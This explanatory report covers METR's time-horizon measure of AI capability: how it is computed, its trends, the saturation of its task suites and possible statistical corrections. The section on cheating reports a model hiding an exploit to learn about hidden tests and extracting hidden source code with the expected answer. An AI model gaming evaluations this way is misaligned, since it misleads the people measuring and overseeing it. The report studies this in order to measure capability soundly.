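# Will time horizons remain the standard measure of AI capability, and what could replace them?

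## What is a time horizon, and why did it become a standard measure?

A time horizon measures an AI system's capability by how long skilled people take to do tasks that the system completes with a given probability. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, more often on shorter tasks and less often on longer ones. Its 80% time horizon, the task length at which it should succeed 80% of the time, is always shorter than its 50% time horizon.

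METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025. METR tests advanced AI models for capabilities that could make them dangerous, and most of its tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Its chart of time horizons against models' release dates soon became one of the best-known pictures of AI progress.

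Benchmarks, the fixed sets of test tasks on which developers compare models, usually cover a narrow band of difficulty. Models start near zero, improve for a while and then reach saturation, where they solve so much of the test that it no longer distinguishes them. Comparing a model from 2019 with one from 2025 therefore meant comparing two different benchmarks by eye. METR wanted a way around this problem. In *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, an AXRP podcast interview recorded in September 2025, METR researcher David Rein described the project as an attempt to get a usable vertical axis for a chart that spans many years.

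METR could have rated tasks by the expertise they demand or by the share of people who fail at them, rather than by hours of human work. Rein said other benchmarks already do this and that it misses something, because models could solve olympiad mathematics that very few people can, yet failed at errands only slightly harder than booking a flight. He wanted to factor out expertise and get closer to measuring agency, the ability to carry a piece of work through many steps. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, reasonably objected that people who know how to solve a simple differential equation can do it in about the time it takes to multiply two two-digit numbers, so a scale of hours gives similar ratings to tasks that most people would call unequal in difficulty. Rein did not claim to have settled the question.

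### How METR arrives at the number

To measure a model's time horizon, METR times skilled people on each task, runs the model on each task several times, and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time people took. The time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50% or 80%.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that set out the method, used a task suite of 170 tasks from three sources:

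- SWAA (Software Atomic Actions) supplied 66 single steps of a programmer's work, each taking between one and 30 seconds. In one of them the solver picks the file most likely to contain a password. METR wrote these so that it could place very weak early models on the scale.
- HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks) supplied 97 self-contained jobs that take people from one minute to 30 hours. The easiest involve looking up a fact on Wikipedia. One job of 56 minutes is to write a script that converts data files, with the conversion rules left for the solver to infer from examples.
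- RE-Bench supplied seven open-ended research problems in machine learning, each rated at eight hours.

A program scores every task, with no human judge.

The human baseline is the measured time that skilled people needed to complete a task. For HCAST and RE-Bench, METR hired professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI, with their screens and audio recorded, and earned bonuses for success and speed. METR's own staff did the SWAA tasks in a web app that could time answers of a second or two. METR used over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which limits the effect of one very slow worker. For RE-Bench, people instead had eight hours to get the best score they could, and their average score became the threshold for success.

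Only 286 of the 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded, and the average leaves out the rest. Rein defended this choice to AXRP by saying that a failure carries little information, because METR may have misjudged the person's expertise, or the person may have got bored or given up early in the hope of an easier task and a surer bonus. A success at least proves that someone can do the task in that time. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out failures makes task lengths come out too short, most of all for long tasks, where the human success rate often falls below one half. They had no human baseline for 21 HCAST tasks and relied on researchers' estimates.

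The AI model works inside a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands, see the results and try again. METR made eight runs per task for the paper and now makes six, according to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which a model tricks the scoring program without doing the task. Each run then counts as a success or a failure.

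What remains is the fit. For each model METR finds the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve, that best matches the successes and failures:

P(success) = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete the task, and h is the model's 50% time horizon. The slope α sets how fast the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. When t = h, the bracket is zero and σ(0) = 1/2, so h is the 50% horizon. Fitting the curve to the data gives h and α. With logarithms to base 2, log h − log t is the number of doublings between the task's length and the horizon.

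A model with h = 4 hours and a slope of 0.7 per doubling has a σ(1.4), or about 80%, chance of completing a one-hour task, which is two doublings below its horizon. Its 80% horizon is therefore about one hour. Its chance of success falls to 67% at two hours, 33% at eight hours, and σ(−1.4), or about 20%, at 16 hours, which is two doublings above the horizon. Real models are similar. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to slopes of roughly 0.54 to 0.69.

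Two numbers determine the whole curve, so the 80% horizon is not an independent measurement. Thomas Kwa, the paper's first author, explained in a January 2026 note for METR that a model's 80% horizon can fall when it improves on tasks it rarely solves, because the new successes flatten the curve. The far ends of the curve are even less reliable. In the example, the 99% horizon is two and a half minutes, but METR does not publish such figures. Kwa estimated that a reliable one would require about 300 highly diverse tasks in each length range, with well under 1% of them broken or mislabelled.

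METR's formula adapts an item response model from educational testing. These models estimate the ability of test-takers and the difficulty of test items together, using only a record of who solved which items. In the common two-parameter form, the chance of a correct answer is σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the person's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is the item's discrimination, or slope. METR replaces b with log t, so it takes difficulty from the human baseline instead of estimating it from the results. Ability θ then becomes log h, which lets ability be expressed in units of time. METR also gives each AI model its own slope, whereas the textbook version gives one to each item.

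Because METR measures difficulty in human time, it can compute each model's horizon separately and express it in minutes. An ordinary item response score has no natural unit and can shift when other test-takers join the data. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, called anchoring to an outside scale the key idea of METR's chart and noted a precedent in the Lexile scale for reading ability. They also defined the measure formally. Let p(t) be a model's average success rate on tasks that take humans time t, drawn from some distribution of tasks; the q-time horizon is the t at which p(t) = q. The definition requires p to fall steadily as t rises, and it ties every horizon to a particular distribution of tasks. The rest of the argument about the measure is largely about whether human time is a good enough stand-in for difficulty, and about which tasks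 METR drew.

### How to read the figure

A time horizon measures tasks by how long they take people. The most common mistake is to read it as the time an AI can work unattended. METR reports that when AI agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do, partly because they write code in one go and need to look up less. An AI with a ten-hour horizon may therefore need far less than ten hours to do a task that takes a person ten. Nor does running overnight on its own show that a system has a ten-hour horizon.

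The parts of a long task must also depend on each other. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. METR means work more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon METR then put at about two hours and 17 minutes, solved around a third every time, another third never, and the rest only on some runs. The 50% chance of success therefore reflects METR's uncertainty about which two-hour tasks a model can do at least as much as it reflects inconsistent performance on the same task.

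METR recommends interpreting a two-hour time horizon as two hours of work for a new hire or freelance contractor who has never seen the project. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the people who maintained the code on a handful of real programming issues from METR's own projects. The contractors took five to 18 times as long. One fix took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor 81 minutes. AI models' success rates were consistent with the contractors' times but lower than the maintainers' times would predict. The sample was tiny, but the result is directly relevant to forecasts of automation because most employees know their own projects well.

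A model's time horizon also depends on the subject of the tasks. Kwa's note for METR reports similar horizons in mathematics but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use, where models had trouble perceiving what was on the screen. He also warned against giving models all work shorter than their 50% horizon, since some jobs are worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more.

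### The trend

Forecasters took notice of time horizons because, when plotted by model release date on a logarithmic scale, they rise along a fairly straight line, which means exponential growth. In March 2025 METR estimated that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. A later revision of METR's paper, which adds OpenAI's o3, gives a doubling time of 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240. In that revision, the horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for o3. Nguyen and Fithian point out that release dates are not used to estimate the horizons, so the method did not build in the exponential pattern.

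In January 2026 METR released TH1.1, a larger suite of 228 tasks. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then compared the doubling times on both suites, using models released up to late 2025.

| Models released | Original suite (170 tasks) | TH1.1 (228 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, with the original estimates for models before 2023 |
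| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure did not change, but recent progress looked faster. The new suite lowered the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 by 57% and 35% and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend between them steeper. METR attributed the change to a somewhat different mix of difficulty in the new tasks, and acknowledged that it had updated the pool without rigid selection criteria. The figures for progress since 2024 are also based on few models, and METR gave no uncertainty interval for them.

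A forecast depends heavily on which row it uses. On TH1.1, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, had a horizon of 320 minutes, about five doublings short of a 167-hour working month. Those doublings would take about 2.7 years at the long-run rate, or 1.2 years at the rate since 2024.

Individual horizons are much less certain than the trend. Even on the larger suite, the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 170 to 729 minutes. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that a later correction to the fitting procedure lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, so the January values are somewhat high. Such errors have a limited effect on the trend because they tend to push all models the same way. For example, a suite with unusually easy tasks raises every model's measured horizon. Kwa and colleagues calculated that getting from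 the 39-minute horizon of OpenAI's o1 to one month would take about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at the pace they assumed. The date would slip by 0.6 years if o1's true horizon were half as long, but by 4.8 years if the doubling time were twice as long.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous outside analyst ErnestScribbler (2026), supports this. ErnestScribbler reran the analysis with human times treated as uncertain estimates. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variant. The horizons rose by 28 to 47% when failed human attempts counted as evidence that a task takes longer, and a systematic error as large as the spread between individual workers would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. These results partly answer Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, a polemic that attacked METR for contrived tasks and for timing a very small,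 biased sample of its own peers. An unrepresentative group of workers would distort the horizons much more than the doubling time. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they should. ErnestScribbler could not test for that without more data from METR.

### How it became a standard

The time horizon is a standard in a loose sense. METR published it regularly, other people cited it, and forecasters used it in their models, but no standards body adopted it.

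Between March 2025 and May 2026, METR added new models to its results 15 times, covering OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and several Chinese developers. It skipped some releases because it had limited capacity. Its tasks also became too easy to measure the strongest models reliably. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even TH1.1 as nearly saturated, and since May the results page has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on METR's newer tasks, TH2.

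The chart became well known outside the field. Nguyen and Fithian write that the *New York Times* compared it to Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, and that it helped rally support for slowing AI development, including from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the US senator Bernie Sanders. According to The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), optimists took the chart as proof that machines with general human abilities were close, safety advocates took it as a sign of catastrophe, and chief executives changed strategy because they believed AI might replace whole departments. The article also says that the chart measures neither lost jobs nor the chance of an AI takeover.

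Forecasters relied on the measure most. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Ramez Naam, traces both *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario of very fast AI progress, and the AI Futures Project's later updates to it back to METR's concept and data. Naam thinks this dependence has badly misled forecasters, but he does not dispute the chart's influence. In early 2026, the post *METR time horizons now 10x year* treated tenfold annual growth in horizons, up from about threefold before 2024, as a reason for its median forecast of artificial general intelligence within three years.

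This dependence makes forecasts sensitive to details that can't yet be determined from the chart. Kwa's note for METR discusses the AI Futures Project's model, which has a parameter for how much harder or easier each successive doubling becomes. Plausible values of that parameter put the first fully automated programmer anywhere from 2028 to 2050, and Kwa saw little data for choosing among them.

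Developers and governments have had less direct connections to the measure. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes its risk assessments of OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before their release. METR also published time horizons for both models. With TH1.1, METR moved its testing to Inspect, open-source software from the UK government's AI Security Institute, but using that software does not amount to official endorsement of time horizons.

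### Four tests for a measure of task size

To extrapolate from the size of tasks, a forecaster needs a metric for size that is measurable, interpretable and sufficient, and that has a stable trend. Human working time is a popular metric, but that doesn't make it fit for forecasting, and it meets some of these requirements better than others.

An attribute of a task is measurable if people can establish its value before any AI can do the task. The time a human needs is easy to measure for tasks that take minutes but expensive to measure for tasks that take days. METR had human baselines for only five of the 31 longest tasks in TH1.1.

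The great strength of hours as a unit is that they are easy to interpret. A manager who has never heard of item response models can guess whether a piece of work takes an afternoon or a month, and so place it on the scale without running a test. The trend has also been reasonably stable so far, with one exponential fitting six years of models tolerably well. Whether growth sped up in 2024 is still a matter of judgement. Rein told AXRP that his low-confidence guess was a switch to a faster exponential with a doubling time of four months.

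Sufficiency is the hardest to satisfy. Human time would be sufficient if, once it was known, no other feature of a task helped to predict a model's success. A tidy two-hour task and a messy one would then be equally hard for a model, and METR could use whatever tasks of each length were easiest to build. Price is a much worse predictor than human time. Kwa's note for METR reports that on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's benchmark of freelance programming jobs, the payment for a job had no correlation with the models' success, although payment ought to track hours. In the original suite, human time accounted for about 80% of the variation in average success rates between tasks, but Kwa and colleagues also found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. If everyday work is messier than METR's tasks, a time horizon overstates how much of that work a model can do.

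## Why did the first task suites run out, and can longer tasks keep the measure going?

METR's first task suites ran out because the best models eventually solved almost every task in them. On 8 May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results page, with a 50% time horizon of at least 16 hours. The same update included METR's warning about measurements above 16 hours. In mid-August, Mythos was still the latest entry, and the page listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon.

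### How a suite stops measuring

METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it solves, because the failures put an upper limit on the estimate of its ability and the successes put a lower limit on it (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, so little remained to set the upper limit.

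The logistic curve shows why long tasks matter so much. Suppose two models have true horizons of 16 and 64 hours, both with a slope of 0.7 per doubling of task length. On two-hour tasks, they would succeed 89% and 97% of the time, a gap that a few badly written tasks could hide. On 16-hour tasks, they would succeed 50% and 80% of the time. Most of the evidence about which model is better therefore has to come from long tasks, and TH1.1 has only 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

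Thirty-one tasks is a small sample for measuring a time horizon. Suppose all 31 took exactly 16 hours, and a model either always or never solved each one. A model with a true horizon of 16 hours should solve about half of them, but luck in the choice of tasks could put its score anywhere from 10 to 21. A model with a 32-hour horizon should also score 21, so even in this simplified case METR could not reliably tell the two models apart.

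The published confidence intervals show much the same pattern as this example. The first three rows below come from METR's TH1.1 release in January 2026, before its March correction. Lee took the last row from METR's results page around the start of April.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Upper end as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes | 1.7 |
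| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes | 2.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5–66 hours | 5.5 |

The interval for Opus 4.6 spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months. Its central estimate was twice that of the previous leader, GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. Lee points out that the sharp acceleration this seemed to show on the chart could be a statistical artefact. He quotes METR's David Rein, who stresses that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

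The extra tasks in TH1.1 helped only briefly. They cut the upper end of the confidence interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, though METR still called the intervals very wide when it released the suite. A month later, Opus 4.6 had a wider interval than Opus 4.5 had had on the original suite.

Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objected that Mythos had exhausted the suite only at an arbitrary success rate of 50%, with plenty of headroom left at 80% and more at 95%. He has a point about the 80% horizon, because Naam puts it at four hours for Mythos and METR has tasks both shorter and longer than that. But at four months per doubling, the 80% horizon would grow from four hours to the suite's 16-hour limit in about eight months. A shortage of very long tasks can also distort the 80% figure, because both horizons come from one fitted curve. A 95% horizon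 would leave more room, but it would be much more sensitive to broken tasks.

Without direct measurements, forecasters could still infer horizons from other scores. Naam cites an estimate by Benjamin Todd, founder of the AI safety organisation 80,000 Hours, that the most powerful models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd converted Anthropic's internal capability index, a single score for a model's general ability, into task length. Such a conversion extends the chart by assuming that the old relationship between the two scales still holds, but it cannot test that assumption.

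### Why long tasks are scarce

METR added longer tasks to its suite in January 2026. All 73 additions came from HCAST, the collection that had already supplied most of the original suite. METR had left them out of its first paper, and they had since passed its quality checks. METR therefore got more long tasks without having to invent a new kind, but leftover tasks like these soon run out. In its progress report the following month, METR noted that most of the tasks behind the original time horizons had taken contractors eight hours or less, so it would have to build new ones.

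Human baselines did not keep up with the number of long tasks. In the original suite, METR had measured human times for six of the 14 tasks of eight hours or more (43%). In TH1.1 that share fell to 16%, and METR used estimates for the rest.

Nguyen and Fithian report that METR typically had about four human attempts per task. At that rate, thirty one-hour tasks would take 120 hours of skilled work, while thirty 40-hour tasks would take roughly 4,800 hours, almost twice the 2,529 hours that went into all the human attempts for the original suite. Since about half of such attempts fail, getting four successes on each 40-hour task could take about 9,600 hours.

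The people being timed also have to work without AI, since otherwise the result would measure a person and a model together. This condition is getting harder to meet. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a survey that asked the company's researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers to two separate questions were 30% of their team's computing power and 40% of its staff. OpenAI's researchers are unusually heavy users, and the survey did not ask about baseline work. Still, people who value their agents anywhere near this much are unlikely to want a week-long job without them.

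Long tasks are also slow to build. The parts of a 40-hour task must depend on each other, the instructions must be clear to someone who has never seen the project, and a program must score every reasonable solution correctly. When METR prepared TH1.1, it removed or revised 40% of the original tasks, usually because a description was confusing, a task was easy to cheat on or the scoring program contained errors. A 40-hour task has more instructions and a larger result to score, so such faults can occur in more places.

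Testing the models takes longer too. METR estimates that a full evaluation of about 1,000 runs should take one day, but it usually takes at least one to two weeks because the software breaks or tasks need repair partway through. Each run has a time limit and a limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. METR checks afterwards whether the token limit was high enough. This check matters more on long tasks, because a model that runs out of tokens fails for a reason that may have little to do with its ability. A higher limit can turn failures into successes without any change to the model, so a time horizon depends on the token limit as well as on the tasks.

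### When cheating decides the result

METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and began to measure its time horizon on TH1.1. The result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating, a problem that more hours of human work would not fix. METR's definition of cheating includes using strategies that the task forbids and exploiting bugs in the test environment.

On METR's ReAct scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol had a higher detected cheating rate than any public model METR had tested. In one case, the model hid an exploit in an intermediate submission to reveal information about the task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR believes the prompts in a scaffold can influence how often a model cheats, so the rate may not depend on the model alone. OpenAI gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning, which can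 help reviewers see what a model was trying to do. The evaluation took place under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about it.

An invented example shows how much the scoring rule can matter. Suppose a model makes 60 runs on 16-hour tasks. It solves the task honestly in 24 runs, fails in 24 and cheats in 12. With a slope of 0.7, three reasonable rules give three different horizons:

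- If every cheat counts as a failure, the success rate is 40% and the horizon is about 11 hours.
- If METR drops the runs with cheating, the success rate is 50% and the horizon is 16 hours.
- If every cheat counts as a success, the success rate is 60% and the horizon is about 24 hours.

None of these rules is clearly right. A model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly, so scoring the run as a failure can understate its ability. Dropping the run introduces a bias if the model cheats mostly on tasks it can't solve. Scoring it as a success gives credit for work an employer would reject. All three rules also count any cheating that METR misses as an honest success.

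METR's policy is to publish a time horizon once a model is public and METR has an estimate it is confident in. In mid-August, seven weeks after the evaluation, its results page had no entry for GPT-5.6 Sol. Longer tasks would not solve this problem and could make it worse, because a run with more steps gives the model more chances to find a flaw in the test.

### How good the data were below the ceiling

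Critics doubted METR's numbers even for models well inside the suite's range. Nathan Witkin, in a polemic in Transformer, also accused METR of being less open about its small sample of human testers than about its artificial tasks. METR describes its contractors as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. This choice is defensible for measuring how long skilled people take to do a task, but it supports Witkin's claim that the sample is unusual.

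METR also says that the contractors who attempted software tasks had more experience than those who attempted machine learning or cybersecurity tasks. If one of these fields supplies many of the longest tasks, the difference could affect the trend by making long tasks look longer or shorter than they should relative to short ones. ErnestScribbler could not test for this kind of bias.

According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR could not obtain a valid human time for 29% of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, in some cases because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead. METR also revised the human times of 26 existing tasks when it moved from the original suite to TH1.1.

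Random errors in these figures are a fairly small problem. When ErnestScribbler treated human times as uncertain, the confidence intervals for the horizons widened by only 14%. Errors in one direction are more serious. The contractors' unfamiliarity with each project makes tasks look longer than they would be for an expert doing their usual job, while leaving out failed attempts makes them look shorter. There is no particular reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

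The number of tasks also overstates the amount of independent evidence. Nguyen and Fithian count 79 families among the 228 tasks in TH1.1, and models tend to succeed or fail together on tasks from the same family. METR gives large families less weight for this reason. The problem is worst for long tasks, because the suite has few of them.

METR's change of software illustrates how noisy horizon estimates can be. METR ran the same models on the original tasks using both its old system, Vivaria, and the newer Inspect. The estimated horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes, while that of GPT-4o fell from 9.2 to 6 minutes. Task-by-task scores showed a statistically significant difference for GPT-4o and o3 but not for Sonnet 4.5, so the increase of a third in Sonnet's horizon may have been chance. On the larger suite, the three models that METR ran on both systems got nearly identical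 horizons, which suggests that the software was not the main source of error.

Contamination, where a model has seen a test task or its solution during training and can succeed by recalling the answer, is harder to assess. METR keeps some tasks private, and when it tests openly available models it uses only hosting companies that retain no data. This closes one route for leaks, but it doesn't help if a task or a close copy of it is already public. New, unpublished tasks are a better defence, so METR has a reason to replace its tasks regularly even when the old ones are still hard enough.

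### The new tasks of November 2026

On 20 November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues published METR's results on TH2, under a title about capabilities getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises the coverage in MIT Technology Review. METR had added tasks that it estimated would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended tasks, some of which depend on judgement.

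*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the main findings, as reported by The Information. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of tasks that the best models could complete was doubling roughly every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold a year.

A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, between the TH1.1 figures for models released since 2023 and since 2024. It gives no sign that growth has stalled. Whether it shows growth speeding up depends on which models METR included.

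The week-long horizon also fits the older data reasonably well. Going from 16 hours to 40 takes 1.3 doublings, or just under five months at the new rate, which is roughly the gap between Mythos Preview and Astra. Forty hours is also at the top of the range Todd inferred from Anthropic's index. This agreement is encouraging but loose, because the 16 hours for Mythos was a lower limit at the edge of what METR could measure, and Todd's figure relied on a conversion from a different scale.

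The weakest part of TH2 is its figures for how long tasks take humans, which Faisal says are mostly estimates. METR can check an expert's estimate for a short task by having a few people do it, but this is expensive for week-long tasks. Errors in the estimates could affect the trend as well as individual horizons. If every task looked twice as long as it is, the doubling time would be unchanged, but a percentage error that grew with task length would change it.

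Suppose experts judge 16-hour tasks correctly but rate an 80-hour task at 160 hours. If the best horizon appears to rise from 16 to 160 hours in a year, the doubling time looks like 3.6 months. The real rise is from 16 to 80 hours, so the true doubling time is 5.2 months. Experts could just as easily err in the other direction, since people often underestimate how long large projects will take, and true growth would then be faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler's finding that doubling times hardly change when human times are uncertain is therefore less reassuring for a suite whose long tasks nobody has timed.

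The relationship between human time and difficulty may also change as tasks get longer. Nguyen and Fithian recommend publishing diagnostic plots alongside time horizons, especially when a benchmark grows to include longer tasks. One such plot compares each task's human time with its difficulty for AI models, to show where extra hours stop making tasks harder. Kinniment and colleagues include robustness checks and an appendix on diagnostics for the time horizon.

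Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed the move towards more creative evaluations, Newsroom America reports. METR staff had found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Kapoor was not surprised that models fell short on such open-ended work, and he thought a fuller understanding would need much more research. Matt Putz of METR expected that trends would remain hard to establish on tasks without a clear test of success. Longer tasks with automatic scoring would not solve that problem.

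OpenAI's internal data, published the same week, show that the 16-hour ceiling came from METR's tasks rather than from technical work in general. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and on 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. On METR's suite, models had passed 50% on tasks of two to four hours more than a year earlier. Part of the gap may come from whose time is used to measure task length. If OpenAI's estimates assume a researcher who knows the project, a three-hour task could take one of METR's contractors far longer. Newsroom America notes that people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

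TH2 has restored METR's ability to place the strongest models on a scale of hours, at least for work that a program can score, but it has only postponed the underlying problem. If horizons grow tenfold in a year, METR will need tasks about ten times as long to stay ahead of them, and every human attempt will take ten times as many hours. Estimating more of the human times would be cheaper than measuring them, but the top of the scale would then increasingly reflect experts' beliefs about how long projects take.

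METR could limit this drift without timing every task. Five 40-hour tasks with eight human attempts each would take about 1,600 hours, well below the total for the original suite. If half the attempts succeeded, each task would have about four measured times. Five tasks would be too few to correct every estimate in TH2, but they would show whether the experts' estimates for week-long work are roughly right or off by a factor of two or more.

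## Can different weights and curves correct the measure?

Better statistics, rather than longer tasks, can correct some errors in time horizons. METR publishes data on which models solved which tasks, so an analyst can reweight the tasks or replace the logistic curve, then recompute the horizons. Hours would remain the unit, old models would remain comparable with new ones, and nobody would have to spend thousands of hours on new human baselines. These are good practical reasons to keep task length as the measure and adjust the estimate, as long as the errors lie in the calculation and not in the tasks.

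An analyst can make four kinds of adjustment:

- Diversity weights reduce the influence of tasks that closely resemble each other.
- Domain weights set how much each field, such as software or mathematics, counts.
- Work-mix weights bring the shares of clean and messy tasks into line with their shares in real jobs.
- A different curve changes the assumed link between a task's length and a model's chance of success.

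Nguyen and Fithian treat choosing weights as choosing which prediction problems to average over. The right weights depend on what work the horizon should describe.

### Similar tasks

METR already applies diversity weights to its task families, which contain one to 20 tasks each. In one family, the solver builds a three-by-three crossword puzzle in one task and a five-by-five puzzle in another.

Each task in a family of n tasks gets the weight 1/√n, so the whole family counts √n times as much as a lone task. A family of 16 counts four times as much, which is a compromise between the 16 times it would count without weights and the one time it would count with weights of 1/n. The square root suits a family of 16 if results on any two of its tasks have a correlation of 0.2, because 16/(1 + 15 × 0.2) = 4. At a correlation of 0.5, the family would be worth fewer than two unrelated tasks.

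Repeated runs overlap in much the same way. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if a model's runs on a task were independent, about 60% of sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual share is 83%, so running a model eight times on one task gives much less information than running it once on eight different tasks.

Diversity weights make little difference to time horizons. Alexander Barry found in a March 2026 note for METR on modelling assumptions that removing them changed the horizons by less than 10%. Changing the tasks has a larger effect. Doubling times were shorter on TH1.1, and METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes the trend as somewhat sensitive to which tasks are in the suite.

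### Different fields

Domain weights could matter far more, because horizons differ widely between fields. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, from July 2025, applied the method to nine existing benchmarks. The best models then had horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes in software, contest mathematics and science questions, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate, about two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's self-driving software grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. The gap is wider still for physical work. Kwa's January 2026 note for METR put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee at about two minutes.

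A single weighted average would hide these gaps. Suppose a model has a horizon of 128 minutes in coding and two minutes in computer use, with a slope of 0.6 per doubling in both, and an analyst weights the two fields equally. The combined horizon is 16 minutes. At that length the model succeeds on 86% of coding tasks and 14% of computer-use tasks, so the combined figure describes neither field. The combined 80% horizon is just over one minute, compared with 26 minutes for coding alone.

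Averages of growth rates have the same problem. Over 20 months, a time horizon that doubles every three months doubles almost seven times, while the one for self-driving doubles once. An equal average of the two growth rates gives a doubling time of about five months, but AI still could not do a job that needs both skills until it had the slower one. METR similarly says that the date of automation probably depends on progress in the last skills that AI acquires. Growth rates may differ less between categories of short reasoning tasks. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures models that answer without first writing out their reasoning, gives doubling times of 246 to 387 days across task categories. Those estimates are noisy because several categories contain few benchmarks.

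Some fields have no meaningful time horizon to weight. On one test of video understanding, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put its 50% time horizon beyond 1,000 minutes. METR left this benchmark out of its main comparison because video length barely predicts whether a model can answer the questions. Including that figure in an average would have made models look far more capable than they were.

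Weights also don't help with fields that nobody has tested. METR points out that management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, rely on skills that are mostly missing from these benchmarks. If researchers publish a separate horizon for each field, they don't have to decide how to weight the fields, and readers can see where evidence is missing.

### The mix of real work

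Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of clean tasks and 40% of messy tasks of the same length. On a suite that is 90% clean, it scores 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 40% = 76%. If real work is half clean and half messy, a representative score would be 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 40% = 60%. An analyst can correct the score from 76% to 60% without rerunning the model by giving each messy task nine times the weight of each clean one.

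The correction also lowers the horizon. If all these tasks take one hour and the slope is 0.7 per doubling, a score of 76% implies a horizon of about 3.1 hours and a score of 60% implies about 1.5 hours. That difference is roughly one doubling, or four months of progress at the recent rate. If the gap between clean and messy tasks stays constant, the correction lowers every model's horizon by a similar factor and does not change the trend.

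This correction works only if the suite has enough messy tasks. In this example, a suite of 100 tasks would have only ten messy ones, and half of the corrected score would depend on them. If the model either always or never solves each task, reweighting raises the standard error from about four percentage points to eight, so the corrected 60% could easily be 50% or 70%.

METR's suite poses a harder problem because it has no very messy tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated tasks on 16 features of messy work, such as irreversible mistakes and changing environments. The average HCAST or RE-Bench task had 3.2 of them, and none had more than eight. They estimate that writing a good research paper would have nine to 15. Giving extra weight to tasks with seven or eight features can't show how a model would do on a task with 12, unless the analyst assumes that the effect of messiness stays linear beyond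 eight.

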